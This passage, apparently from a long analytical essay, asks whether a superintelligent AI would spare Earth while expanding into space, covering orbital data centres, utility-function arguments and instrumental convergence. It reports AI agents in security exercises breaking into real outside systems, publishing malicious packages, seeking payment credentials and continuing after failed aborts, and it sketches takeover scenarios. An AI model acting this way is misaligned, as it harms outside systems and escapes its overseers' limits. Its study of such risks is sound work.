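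A superintelligence could probably do much better than these estimates. Robots that serviced satellites would solve the repair problem, and factories on the Moon would avoid most of the launch cost. On Earth, each new data centre makes it harder to find land and power for the next, and the study estimates that the eventual limit on growth is about a billion times higher in space. An AI that kept growing would therefore end up with nearly all its machines in space. However, the machines left on Earth could still cover the planet, even if they were a negligible fraction of the total.

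### Cooling a gigawatt

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into waste heat. On Earth, air and water carry that heat away, but in a vacuum a machine can only radiate it. People who think of space as cold tend to underestimate how difficult this is. Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, described orbiting computers as "little volcanoes of servers" at a conference, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026).

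The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that each square metre of a surface radiates:

P = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), and ε is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator. Take a flat panel at 300 K, or 27°C, with white paint of emissivity 0.92 on both sides, in low orbit and facing the Sun:

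- Each side radiates 0.92 × 459 = 423 watts per square metre, so each square metre of panel sheds 845 watts.
- The paint absorbs 9 percent of the direct sunlight, which adds 123 watts.
- Infrared radiation from Earth, and sunlight reflected off it, add about 63 watts.
- The panel therefore gets rid of about 660 watts per square metre.

One gigawatt divided by 660 watts is about 1.5 million square metres, or a square roughly 1.2 kilometres on a side.

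The paint and the orbit are those in Forethought's model. In that model, the paint absorbs only 9 percent of both sunlight and Earth's infrared, but a surface that radiates infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting the infrared figure raises the area from 1.4 to 1.5 square kilometres.

Collecting a gigawatt of solar power with panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites takes about 8 square kilometres, more than five times the area of the radiator. The radiator's weight is a bigger concern than its size. At the 3.6 kilograms per square metre that the study assumes, including pipes and pumps, it weighs about 5,500 tonnes, or 36 Starship loads. Radiators as heavy per square metre as those on the International Space Station would weigh 77,000 tonnes and need more than 500 loads. Nobody has yet flown the lighter kind on anything like this scale.

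Hotter machines would shed heat much faster, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. A surface at 600 K radiates sixteen times as much as one at 300 K. Today's chips slow down at about 85°C (358 K), but an AI might design chips for space that tolerate more heat. The World Economic Forum (2026) suggests that cooling may lead builders to use many small satellites, with the chips close to the radiators, instead of one giant station.

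Cooling adds weight and cost to machines in space but would not keep them out of it. Cooling is easier on Earth only while the air and oceans can absorb the heat without warming too much.

### Building in both places

Several companies are trying to put data centres in orbit, which is the nearest thing to a real test of whether machines are better off there. Elon Musk predicted that within 36 months space would be the most economical place for AI, and a week later SpaceX merged with xAI, his AI company, according to Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon*. In June 2026 SpaceX showed a satellite design called AI1, with 150 kilowatts of computing, a 70-metre span and a liquid-cooled radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026).

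On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission, the American satellite regulator, approved Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of up to a million such data-centre satellites. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reports that this was the first American authorisation for a network designed to process data in orbit, and that it requires SpaceX to have all the satellites in orbit by 2040. At 150 kilowatts each, a million satellites would provide 150 gigawatts of computing. That is more than the roughly 100 gigawatts of data centres that forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by 2030, but less than 1 percent of the power the human economy uses.

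Putting 150 gigawatts in orbit would take a huge increase in launches. The site approvals in force in May 2026 limited Starship to 145 flights a year, enough to launch about half a gigawatt. At that rate, it would take three centuries. The approved orbits run from 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. The highest of these are at altitudes where Forethought expects radiation to damage chips fastest.

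Google is at an earlier stage. On 1 October 2026 it launched a prototype for Project Suncatcher, its plan for clusters of satellites carrying the AI chips it designs for its data centres. Maxwell (2026), in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*, describes the satellite as the size of a refrigerator. It carries four chips to test how they cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*.

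The start-up Starcloud put a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia processor into orbit in 2025. It wants to build a station out of modules of about 40 megawatts each. Forethought judged Starcloud's published cost estimates too optimistic. A Chinese project, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, has twelve working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models on them.

Experts who spoke to The Intercept (2026) said that doing anything in space is still extremely expensive compared with doing it on the ground, and some questioned the point of putting data centres there. Forethought thinks orbit will hold no meaningful share of AI computing before 2030 but could take much or even most new computing capacity during the 2030s. That forecast assumes that AI does not transform the economy first, so it excludes the kind of AI that might leave Earth for space.

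Google's parent company, Alphabet, shows no sign of cutting back its investment on Earth. It spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier. It expects to spend about $200 billion in the whole year and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Very little of that can be for space, where Google has one small satellite carrying four chips.

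SpaceX is the harder case because it has the rockets and the strongest interest in using them. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) reports that the company put 86 percent of its second-quarter capital spending into AI computing. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reports that total capital spending rose to $19.6 billion in the third quarter and that analysts expect it to nearly triple by 2028. These figures do not separate ground from orbit, so some of the money may be for satellites. But SpaceX was already renting computing to Anthropic and Google when it had no data centres in orbit, so that computing was on the ground.

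These two companies show that an organisation can plan seriously for space while expanding as fast as it can on Earth, which is what Soares said an AI would do. They prove little about a superintelligence, though, because neither has anywhere in orbit to move to yet. If orbit becomes cheaper, new chips will go there and building on the ground may well fall. Even then, it could fall because chips are scarce, which both Forethought and Space Daily see as a likely limit on growth. An AI that could make as many chips as it wanted would not have to choose between Earth and orbit.

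Companies also go to orbit partly because other people slow or block construction on Earth. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take five years in parts of the United States, and by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth more than $98 billion, according to an industry estimate that Forethought cites. A satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies and has no neighbours to object. An AI that obeyed human law would have the same reason to go, and an agreement to keep AIs off Earth would give it a stronger one. But an AI powerful enough to ignore planning boards could build on Earth much more easily than Google or SpaceX can.

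## Which goals would claim both Earth and space

An AI with all the chips and rockets it needed would choose to leave Earth alone only if it reached a point where more resources were of no use to it. Whether such a point exists depends on the AI's goals.

Researchers usually describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. The agent multiplies each outcome's score by the chance that a plan leads to it, then adds up the results. This sum is the plan's expected utility, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

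### Goals without a limit

The standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. In the earlier example, an AI with a million units of resources in space gains another 0.9 by taking Earth. The paperclip AI would turn those 0.9 units into more paperclips, so it would take Earth no matter how many paperclips it already had.

An AI would still prefer to have Earth as well as space even if each additional paperclip mattered less to it than the one before. Suppose its score goes up by one point each time its resources grow tenfold. A million units then score 6 and 1,000,000.9 units score about 6.0000004, so the AI prefers the larger amount. Putting a ceiling on the score isn't enough to change this. A score of R/(R + 1), where R is the AI's resources, never reaches 1 but keeps rising as R grows. Earth would be worthless to the AI only if its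 goal had a bliss point, a level beyond which more resources add nothing.

Goals without a bliss point can sound modest. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could always use another computer. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), quotes Bostrom's claim that such an AI would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources". Schmidhuber once proposed giving AIs the single aim of finding simple explanations for whatever they observe, and expected them to value humans as a source of science and art. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page of their book's online supplement, that machines would serve this aim far better. The AI could build devices that turn a short number into complicated-looking data and then reveal the number, which would supply puzzles and their simple explanations thousands or millions of times faster than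 people could. Such an AI could always use more devices, and so more matter and energy.

### A million objects

An AI could instead have a goal with a clear end, such as to get and keep exactly one million objects. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, which makes its expected utility equal to its chance of success. A workshop could make the objects, so the AI seems to have no use for a planet.

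But it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, its sensors may be faulty, or a meteorite may hit the warehouse. More resources would pay for recounts, spare parts and guards. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with R units has a 1/R chance of failure, so that doubling its resources halves the risk. Taking Earth adds 0.9 units, as before, and lowers the chance of failure by about 0.9/R²:

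| Units the AI already has | Chance of failure | Reduction from taking Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 120 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1.1 trillion |

If taking Earth carried no risk, even a one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance of success would be worth having, because the AI has nothing else to spend its resources on. But if attacking a planet full of people had a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the whole project, the gain would exceed the risk only while the AI had fewer than about 950 units (the square root of 0.9/0.000001). An AI that already had a million units would therefore not take Earth.

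For a goal like this, the size of space can protect Earth. The more resources the AI has elsewhere, the less Earth can add, until even a small risk from taking Earth outweighs the gain. But this protection comes late, because the AI has the most to gain from Earth while it is still short of resources. There is also no protection if people are likely to make the AI fail at its goal. If humans left alone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of interfering with the objects, the AI would accept a one-in-a-million risk to prevent it.

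Much also depends on how long the AI must keep the objects. If it needs them only on a particular day, it is finished when that day ends. If its score rises with every year the objects survive, it will want energy to guard and repair them, and twice the energy might last twice as long. That goal has no bliss point, even though the number of objects is fixed.

### Satisficers, deadlines and borders

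If the AI in the example were a satisficer that settled for a 99 percent chance of success, 100 units would be enough. But it would have no reason to spare Earth, because a plan that covers the planet with guard posts would also meet the 99 percent standard. If the AI thought of that plan first, it could carry it out.

Yudkowsky argues that satisficing is also unstable. A satisficer could easily meet its standard by building a maximizer and leaving the work to it. He compares the AI to a very lazy person who can make genies that are not lazy, and for whom making them "might be the most lazy thing they could do". The AI could also rewrite its own code to become a maximizer. This argument shows only that a satisficer may build or become a maximizer. Running a workshop would meet the standard too, and the choice depends on how the AI searches for plans and what it counts as effort. Still, if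 an AI found it easier to write a maximizer than to run a workshop, making that choice once would be enough to create one.

Many goals have a deadline, which can make hoarding resources pointless. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to gather resources would only delay it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes a similar point about a player in a timed chess game, who should not spend the time building up funds to play better chess. She adds that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little reason to train AIs with very distant goals.

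A short deadline would give an AI more reason to stay out of space than to leave Earth alone. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible by the end of the year would have no time to mine Mercury, and nearly everything it could reach would be on Earth. Discounting, which means giving less weight to the more distant future, has a weaker effect than a deadline. At 5 percent a year, a paperclip made a century from now counts for about 0.6 percent of one made today. But an AI whose machines doubled every year would still do better to build more machines before making paperclips, because one machine today would become two next year, and a 5 percent discount would only slightly reduce that gain.

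Limiting a goal to one region has a different weakness, because the AI may still take resources from outside that region. Suppose an AI cares only about what happens inside one laboratory. If it can always improve the laboratory, it has a use for materials from outside and no objection to stripping the places they come from. In the toy universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent got energy by burning the region it did not care about. The limit protects Earth only if the AI can reach a point where it has no use for further improvements to the laboratory, or if it also cares about what happens outside.

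### Noah Smith's contented AI

The economics writer Noah Smith suggested in *My thoughts on AI safety* (15 December 2025) that an AI could give itself a bliss point. The post explains why he was not very afraid that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the central passage in *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*.

Economists usually assume local nonsatiation, meaning that whatever people have, they would prefer some slightly different bundle of goods. Smith argues that this assumption fails for an AI that can rewrite its utility function, because it could make itself fully satisfied and then "would simply have no use for infinite water, energy, or land". He suggests giving fairly smart AIs this ability so that each could turn itself into "a harmless stoner". He sees people moving the same way, because as societies grow richer they buy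 more services and their consumption of goods levels off. Consumption has levelled off for some goods in some rich countries, but the world now extracts more than three times as much material each year as in 1970.

An agent normally judges a change of goals by the goals it has now. A paperclip maximizer that considered making itself content would foresee that it would then stop making paperclips. That would be a disaster by its current goal, so it would refuse, much as most parents would refuse a pill that made them happy but indifferent to their children.

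*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when this reply holds. An agent leaves its goals alone if it foresees the effects of rewriting itself and scores them with its current utility function. If it scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, it gains by switching to one that gives every outcome the maximum score. The paper's example is a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface and enters a command that fixes its score at the maximum. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion about goal preservation and quoted Schmidhuber in support. Schmidhuber had designed a self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine, which can change its utility function only after proving that "the rewrite is useful according to the present utility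 function".

Smith's proposal therefore needs an AI with what Everitt and colleagues consider a design fault. Such AIs may well be built, since the researchers expect designers who overlook self-modification to create faulty agents. But a maximizer without this fault would never rewrite itself to become content, even if its developer gave it the power to do so.

Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent which drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unmet. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. The critic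 thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is choosing to prevent it. Southan told other readers there that the paper does not predict that AIs will change their goals, and agreed that an AI might keep them for other reasons. Even if Southan is right about rationality, Smith still needs a reason to expect an AI to choose contentment.

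Even if the AI does choose contentment, it may still want resources to protect that state. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess AI with the perfect score only has to stop anyone from changing the score back. Contentment that lasts only while the machine runs undisturbed is a bounded goal, like the million objects. The AI would want power, spare parts and some defence against its owners, but each addition would be worth less than the one before. Smith's other proposal, to develop space so that AIs and humans compete less for resources, could help with an AI like this, because if resources were easier to get elsewhere, it would sooner reach the point where Earth was not worth a fight.

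An AI that was content with any outcome, including being switched off, would be harmless but useless to the company that built it. By February 2026, Smith sounded less relaxed. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, he compared living alongside AI to "sleeping next to a tiger".

### How strongly an AI would pursue its goals

A real AI would probably want many things, and some of those wants would have limits. Yudkowsky thinks that a single want without a limit is enough to give the AI a reason to take Earth as well as space. If training gives an AI a hundred separate wants, he expects that the AI could always satisfy at least one of them a little more by using more energy. Once the other ninety-nine are satisfied, only that one affects what the AI does with the next unit of resources.

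If an AI had a hundred wants, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being unlimited, the chance that at least one was unlimited would be 99.4 percent. Yudkowsky argues that wants are more likely to be unlimited than limited, because training would have to produce an extra mechanism to limit them in space, time or effort. But the same training would produce all the wants, so they might share the same limits. If the AI cared even slightly about the people on Earth, that want might also count against taking the planet.

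Grace questions whether an AI would serve its utility function at every opportunity. No physical system can do that perfectly, because the calculations are too hard, so she places real systems on a range from an ordinary thermostat to one that buys research, influences the culture and builds "a vast mining empire" to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She thinks systems in between could reliably do useful work without searching for strange new ways to do it. For example, an AI might try to make Walmart profitable as a good manager would, without trying to rebuild the universe for Walmart's benefit.

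She also argues that the market may favour such systems. If maximizers are hard to control, they will cause their owners trouble long before they destroy anything. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But owners would not bear all the harm their AIs cause, so she expects them to build AIs that pursue goals more strongly than is good for society.

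Yudkowsky answers that hard problems call for tenacity. A chess program such as Stockfish fights for every pawn because it searches for moves that lead to a win, not because it cares about pawns. Programmers could build a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two when it was sure of winning, but that would take extra work. He thinks a company that trains AIs to cure cancer will get AIs that keep trying after they fail, and that it will earn more from those that try hardest. This is a good reason to expect AIs to work hard at the problems people give them. But Grace's Walmart manager also works hard, and the argument doesn't establish that an AI's effort would spread to everything within reach.

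Philosophers have debated instrumental convergence, the more general claim that most intelligent agents will pursue resources and other means that help with almost any goal. Gallow tested it by imagining a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He proved that such an agent is as likely to prefer one option as the other in any single decision between two options, so he found no general bias towards acquiring resources. He also distinguishes between benefiting from resources and pursuing them. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one because he doesn't think the money is worth the effort.

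Analyzing a single decision leaves out the main reason to want resources, which is what the agent can do with them later. When Gallow let one choice lead to others, he found a bias towards keeping options open. In one of his examples, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and the agent has no reason to expect the first to be the best, it will wait nine times out of ten. Gallow also found that in many simple cases, agents keep their desires more often than they change them, which counts against Smith's proposal.

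Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original claim. He agrees that we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. But he thinks the claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it prefers. A superintelligence that already controlled the rest of the solar system would be nearly in this position. By this reasoning, it would gain by controlling Earth too, as long as doing so took few resources. It could control Earth without using it up, however, and an AI that wanted to keep its options open might hesitate to destroy something it could not replace.

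Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful for many goals but asks how far agents would go to get it. He writes that money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. In his view, predicting a catastrophe requires arguing that AIs will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they will accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He finds no good argument for this. As evidence that AIs can weigh other concerns, he reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research.

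A model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what it will do at work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. Thorstad's larger point still gives a reason to doubt that AIs will be indifferent to people, but it offers little support for the leaving argument. An indifferent AI would have no scruples to hold it back, and the availability of resources in space would not change that.

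### Which AIs would survive selection

Even if most AIs wanted little, people or competition might filter out the ones that did. Yudkowsky imagines OpenAI building an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call it a failure and build another. It would do the same if its AI turned into Smith's harmless stoner.

If an AI left for Jupiter, the company that built it would still have its engineers, data centres and customers, and would try to make the next model stay. People would go on building superintelligences until one stayed or something stopped them. If the first AI stopped them to avoid having rivals, it would not be leaving humanity alone.

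Developers therefore select for AIs that stay on Earth and work. They do not directly select for AIs that take everything, since a model that seized more than its task required would alarm its owners if they noticed. Schmidhuber describes a different kind of selection, which begins once AIs multiply on their own. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture*, an April 2023 article, he predicted that most AIs would have to follow the resources into space to multiply, and added, "Those who don't won't have an impact."

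He is probably right that AIs that stay on Earth will end up as a tiny minority, because so little of the Sun's light reaches Earth. Competition therefore strongly favours going to space. But in the long run, an AI that takes everything except Earth would be almost exactly the same size as one that takes everything, so competition would do very little to favour either, at least once the expansion is far along. It would therefore do little to protect Earth. If ninety-nine groups of AIs passed over Earth and the hundredth wanted it, the ninety-nine would have to defend it for Earth to survive.

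Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that selection seldom produces restraint. Foxes hunt rabbits until the rabbit population collapses and many foxes starve, because a fox that eats more leaves more cubs than one that holds back. In the late 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues succeeded in breeding beetles for slow population growth. Some of the beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some ate larvae, but none abstained from food. AI developers have more control than beetle breeders, since they can inspect and retrain a model. But a developer who selected AIs for low resource use could also get an unintended result, such as an AI that hid how much it used.

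### How persistent AI agents already are

Yudkowsky's evidence for tenacity is a 2024 test in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a hacking exercise. The goal was to find a hidden piece of text called a flag, but the target computer had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control program, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag.

Newer models have gone much further. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during similar exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

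In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the address. To buy the number, it tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In a later simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

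This is a small example of instrumental convergence. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to get money, which was useful to it only as a step towards the flag. The example also suggests why a limited task may not limit an agent's actions. If the agent cannot finish the task by permitted means, it never reaches the point where it would stop, and it may keep looking for other means.

But an agent can use more and more means to reach a fixed goal without wanting unlimited resources. Finding the flag would have completed the exercise. An agent that kept collecting money, computers or passwords for later use after finding the flag would be stronger evidence of an unlimited appetite. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents. Some of the models tried to stop. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, and an internal research model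 ended its attack when it realised that the target was real. But the internal model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, which makes its decision to stop less reassuring.

These incidents count against Grace's suggestion that useful AIs might rarely look for strange routes to their goals. They fit her Walmart example better, since the models stuck to their assigned jobs, though recklessly. They are little evidence of what a superintelligence would do with a solar system. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has ever offered the universe to the easygoing people his readers know, so their quiet lives don't prove they would turn it down, and the same is true of Claude.

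## Why growth would start with Earth's resources

The factories, power stations and refined metals an AI would need for its first rocket are all on Earth. Critics therefore reply that a superintelligence would use Earth's resources first, even though space has more. This applies even to an AI whose long-term plans lay entirely in space.

Yudkowsky gave a version of this reply in 2023, while answering listeners' questions on the podcast Bankless. One host asked why an AI couldn't leave Earth for somewhere more interesting and ignore people. According to *Transcript*, a written record of the session, Yudkowsky answered that it could if it wanted to, but that it would "get to colonize the universe slightly earlier" if it used up the easily reached energy on Earth's surface on its way out.

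In Yudkowsky's account, an AI connected to the internet would begin by getting people to do things for it, and many would be glad to help. Because people are very slow by its standards, it would use them to build faster machinery and then stop needing them. He expects that machinery to be microscopic factories, which nobody has yet built. An AI that had only ordinary robots would depend on existing industry for longer.

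In an online exchange, one participant argued that an AI would find space much easier than humans do because it has no body to keep alive. Another replied that it would find strip mines easier too, and noted that people still dig them in Australia even though they know the asteroids are full of metal. Being better than humans at spaceflight doesn't make resources in space easier for an AI to get than those on Earth.

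That is a good answer for an AI's first machines. The same participant also claimed that closer resources will always be easier to harvest, but which resources are closer depends on where the machines are, and a factory on the Moon is closer to lunar rock than to Earth's.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose an industry doubles in size every T years. If it starts with 1 + f times as much as it otherwise would have, it reaches every later size sooner by

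time saved = T × log₂(1 + f)

The logarithm is the number of doublings it skips by starting with more. If T is one year, starting with 10 percent more (f = 0.1) saves 0.14 years, or 50 days, and starting with twice as much (f = 1) saves one year.

An industry that starts 10 percent larger and doubles every year stays 10 percent larger, and 50 days ahead, no matter how long it grows. The larger start would cut the time needed to capture the Sun's whole output from 44 years to 43.86, so Yudkowsky's "slightly" is the right word. A maximizer would still want the 50 days, since probes that leave earlier can reach a few more galaxies.

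The gain from using existing industry at all is far larger. Today's economy runs on 20 terawatts, 20 million times the power of a single one-megawatt factory that can copy itself. An AI that left the economy alone and started from such a factory would need about 24 doublings to catch up to where an AI that took over the economy began. At one doubling a year, it would be about 24 years behind. An AI in a hurry has a strong reason to start with Earth's industry, but a much weaker one to take the last forest or wheat field.

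Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, estimate that supplying the world's food takes 15 to 30 percent of all the energy people use, most of it from fossil fuels. Suppose an AI controlled the whole economy, the economy doubled every year, and its growth depended on the energy left after feeding everyone. If the AI stopped feeding people at the start, the economy would reach any later size about three to six months sooner. That delay from feeding people would not grow with the economy, because eight billion people need a roughly constant amount of food. After five doublings, supplying it would take less than 1 percent of the AI's energy.

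A few months would matter more if several AIs were competing. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Christiano made a related argument in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that going a couple of days faster hardly changes the total the AIs end up with, but could win one of them a much larger share. He thought such a conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die if AIs took over. Soares doubted that there would be long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano expected.

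### Burning the biosphere

In his post, Soares wrote from memory that the living matter on a given area holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on that area, the same ratio as in his paper with Benson-Tilsen. He warned that he had not done the calculation for years.

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. About 470 billion tonnes are on land and 6 billion are in the sea, with most of the rest in microbes deep underground. Schramski and colleagues use a figure of 35 billion joules of chemical energy per tonne of carbon. Averaged over day and night, sunlight at the surface provides about 185 watts per square metre, or 16 million joules per square metre a day, both on land and at sea.

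| | Energy in living things, per square metre | Equivalent in sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 111 million joules | 7 days |
| Sea | 0.6 million joules | 52 minutes |
| Whole planet, including deep microbes | 38 million joules | 2.4 days |

Soares's figure is a little high for land and about four times too high for the planet as a whole. It is easier to defend if the AI wants electricity, because a power station turns roughly 35 percent of the heat from burning wood into electricity, while a solar panel converts about 20 percent of the light that hits it. Burning the living matter on a square metre of land would therefore yield about as much electricity as solar panels would produce from twelve days of sunshine on the same area.

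All living things together hold about 19 billion trillion joules of energy, 36 times what humanity used in 2013. That would be a large reserve for an AI that had just taken over the human economy. But the AI would have to build furnaces and generators to use this energy, and after its industry had doubled in size five times, it would be using about that much every year.

It would also have better fuels than biomass. Schramski and colleagues estimate that recoverable nuclear fuel holds about 500 billion trillion joules, about 26 times the energy in the biosphere, and that recoverable fossil fuels hold somewhat under 40 billion trillion. Coal is also easier to collect and burn than wood, because it lies in thick seams near existing railways and power stations, while forests are wet and spread over large areas. An AI would therefore be more likely to clear a forest to use the land than to burn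 the wood.

### Getting material off Earth

Earth's resources are the nearest ones to an AI's first machines, but moving them into space takes a lot of energy. To escape a planet's gravity without further propulsion, an object must leave the surface at the escape velocity v, which takes v²/2 joules per kilogram. The table uses the escape velocities in NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet*. Its last column gives the lift-off mass per tonne that escapes, including the empty rocket in that tonne. The calculation assumes an exhaust speed of 3.5 kilometres per second, typical of a good chemical engine, and ignores air resistance and the extra fuel a rocket burns while climbing.

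| | Escape velocity | Energy per kilogram | Lift-off mass per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 63 million joules | 25 tonnes |
| Mercury | 4.3 km/s | 9 million joules | 3.4 tonnes |
| Moon | 2.4 km/s | 3 million joules | 2 tonnes |

Sixty-three million joules is about 17 kilowatt-hours, which costs only a couple of dollars from the grid. Most of the difficulty, shown in the last column, is that a rocket must also lift the fuel it has not yet burned. The Moon and Mercury have almost no air, so an AI could avoid rockets there by using a long electric track to launch cargo straight into space.

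These numbers weaken the case for taking Earth apart to supply space industry. An AI building solar collectors near Mercury could get metal from Mercury using a seventh of the energy it would take to get it from Earth. It would want things from Earth that are hard to make elsewhere, such as chips, precision tools and the first robots, which weigh very little compared with the planet.

*AI and planet Earth are incompatible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that an AI would prefer the Moon for industry in general. It claims that mining, processing and manufacturing there take "orders of magnitude less energy" because gravity is low. That may be true of lifting things, but much of the energy in heavy industry goes into heat and chemistry, which gravity hardly affects. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 million joules of electricity on Earth and would take about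 as much on the Moon. The Moon also has very little carbon or water, and most of its surface is dark for two weeks at a time. On Earth, people have already smelted tens of billions of tonnes of steel.

An AI could therefore find Earth the best place to begin, even though it is a poor place from which to supply industry elsewhere. The difficulty of launching material from Earth gives the AI a reason to move the growth of its space industry off the planet early. It doesn't give the AI a reason to close the industry it already has here, because goods used on Earth, such as robots built for use in Ohio, don't need to be launched.

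### How fast automated industry could double

A head start could save weeks or years, depending on the doubling time. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated the doubling time from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Smelting aluminium, for example, takes ore, electricity and machinery, which all take other products to produce. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points.

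Binder assumed that robots and computers did all the work and that the economy put all its output into building more capacity. Using only the production methods of 2017, he found that output would double in about a year, or in well under two years including construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers to staff extra factories. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out.

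The one-year doubling time is for an economy that sets aside nothing for human consumption. Binder calculates that it would be 20 months if half of all output went to people. Supplying a fixed amount of food would slow growth much less, because the food's share of output would shrink as the economy grew. After several doublings, keeping people alive would take less than half of output.

Growth would also start slowly, because there are few robots today and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects total economic output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions a year within a few years.

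That would be a sharp break from current growth. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years on average across all types. Shortages of high-precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, currently limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly thirty times what factories make now. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, but output can't grow much faster than it does today until new factories open. Binder's forecast assumes heavy investment in those factories once AI can do the work. That is plausible, but the factories would still take time to build.

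In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a much shorter doubling time of one week, and how natural resources might limit this growth. They describe three phases, in which AIs would first direct human workers, then run machines that copy themselves without human help, and finally build things atom by atom.

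We know that very fast copying is possible because living things do it. A comment under *The industrial explosion*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days. The commenter imagines an AI breeding small, fast-growing organisms, merging them into larger biological robots and using those to build ordinary mines and factories. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better example than fruit flies, which eat food that plants have already made. It can double in a few days using little more than sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals. But neither organism makes steel or computer chips, and nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials at anything like that speed.

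A doubling time of one or two years is the best-supported estimate, because it comes from records of how industries actually produce things. A superintelligence would improve on the methods of 2017, so its doubling time would probably be shorter, though we can only guess by how much.

### When people would be in danger

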